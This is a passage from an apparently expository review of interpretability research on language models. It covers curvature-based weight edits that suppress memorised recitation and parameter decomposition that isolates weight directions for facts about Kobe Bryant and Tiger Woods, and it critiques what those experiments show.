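| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Recitation of famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries.

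The same matrices therefore contain some directions that are needed for recitation and others that can support reasoning without them. Activity measured before any edit is consistent with this. At layer 22, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. These differences are modest, so the model uses most of the same weights for both kinds of text, but to different degrees.

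But a direction that few inputs use isn't necessarily a token-specific association. Gromov's network adds numbers by a general rule, and if only one text in 10,000 contained a sum, the weights for that rule would also have low average curvature. The edited model's arithmetic may have worsened because it lost memorised sums or because it lost the precise part of a general procedure. In one GSM8K problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220, which either loss could explain. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about the cause. A useful next step would be to test whether the edited model fails on scattered sums or makes the same kind of error on all of them.

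The researchers chose late layers because editing them worked best against recitation, but in Pythia 2.8B the layers that look up athletes are early ones. Most factual recall may have survived because the edit came after the lookup, in which case the result is weak evidence about how the facts are stored. Recitation also seems easy to disrupt. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest directions of the matrices in layer 21 without using any data, reduced recitation to 3.0% and raised perplexity about as much as the first edit did.

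The clearest separation of memorised answers from general processing comes from an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. Removing low-curvature directions from the first and last feed-forward layers reduced the share of these random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for the same images 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a general way to classify the randomly labelled images as well as memorising an answer for each, and the edit removed the memorised answers without harming the general method. Unlike most of the language tests, this one includes inputs absent from training. A comparison with the two layers removed entirely would make it stronger, because the general method might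 depend mostly on the layers between them.

### Directions for two athletes

An edit based on curvature removes a great many directions at once. *Parameter decomposition* tries to isolate the few that a given input needs. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to GPT-2 small with just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

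W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

in which part *c* responds to inputs along v_c and adds an output along u_c. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original matrix and so that each sentence needs as few of them as possible. It also turns the supposedly unneeded parts down by random amounts, and the model's output has to stay the same.

In the first feed-forward layer, the researchers found two parts that were active only for Bryant, one at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and one at "Bryant", and one part that was active only at "Woods". Removing an athlete's corresponding directions from the original model sharply lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete, but had much less effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, the probability fell most when both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions were removed. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete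 in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

This is causal evidence for a narrow effect in one layer. Removing that whole layer destroys the model's predictions in general, so removing it can't show anything specific about golf. Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts. They also report that the model still gives the right sport without the layer where an edit works best, and conclude that the fact can't be in that layer. That doesn't follow if the model stores the fact in several places.

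The evidence for storage in the first layer is also incomplete, because it compares only two sentences, one about Woods and one about Bryant. A part counts as specific to Woods if the sentence about Bryant doesn't need it, but that part might respond to anyone called Woods or to golfers' names in general. It might also help the model to recognise the name, in which case removing it should impair recall of other facts about Woods, such as his nationality. Testing how removal affects questions about his nationality, other golfers and other people called Woods would distinguish these possibilities.

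Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to every layer of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. They also made the test of unneeded parts much harder. Their training procedure searches for the combination of these parts whose removal does the most damage, instead of turning parts down at random, and the output has to survive that removal. Random removal can easily miss two parts that back each other up. Earlier studies, including one of GPT-2 small, had not measured whether their results would pass this harder test.

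Bushnaq and colleagues report that most of the resulting parts are easy to interpret. They used these parts to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between possessive pronouns such as "his" and "her", and to change its predictions about emotions by editing weights by hand. Closing a bracket is plausibly a shared operation, since it should work whatever words the brackets contain. To confirm that a part carries out this operation, researchers would have to test it on words that played no role in finding it, as Niu and colleagues did with the number neurons in BERT.
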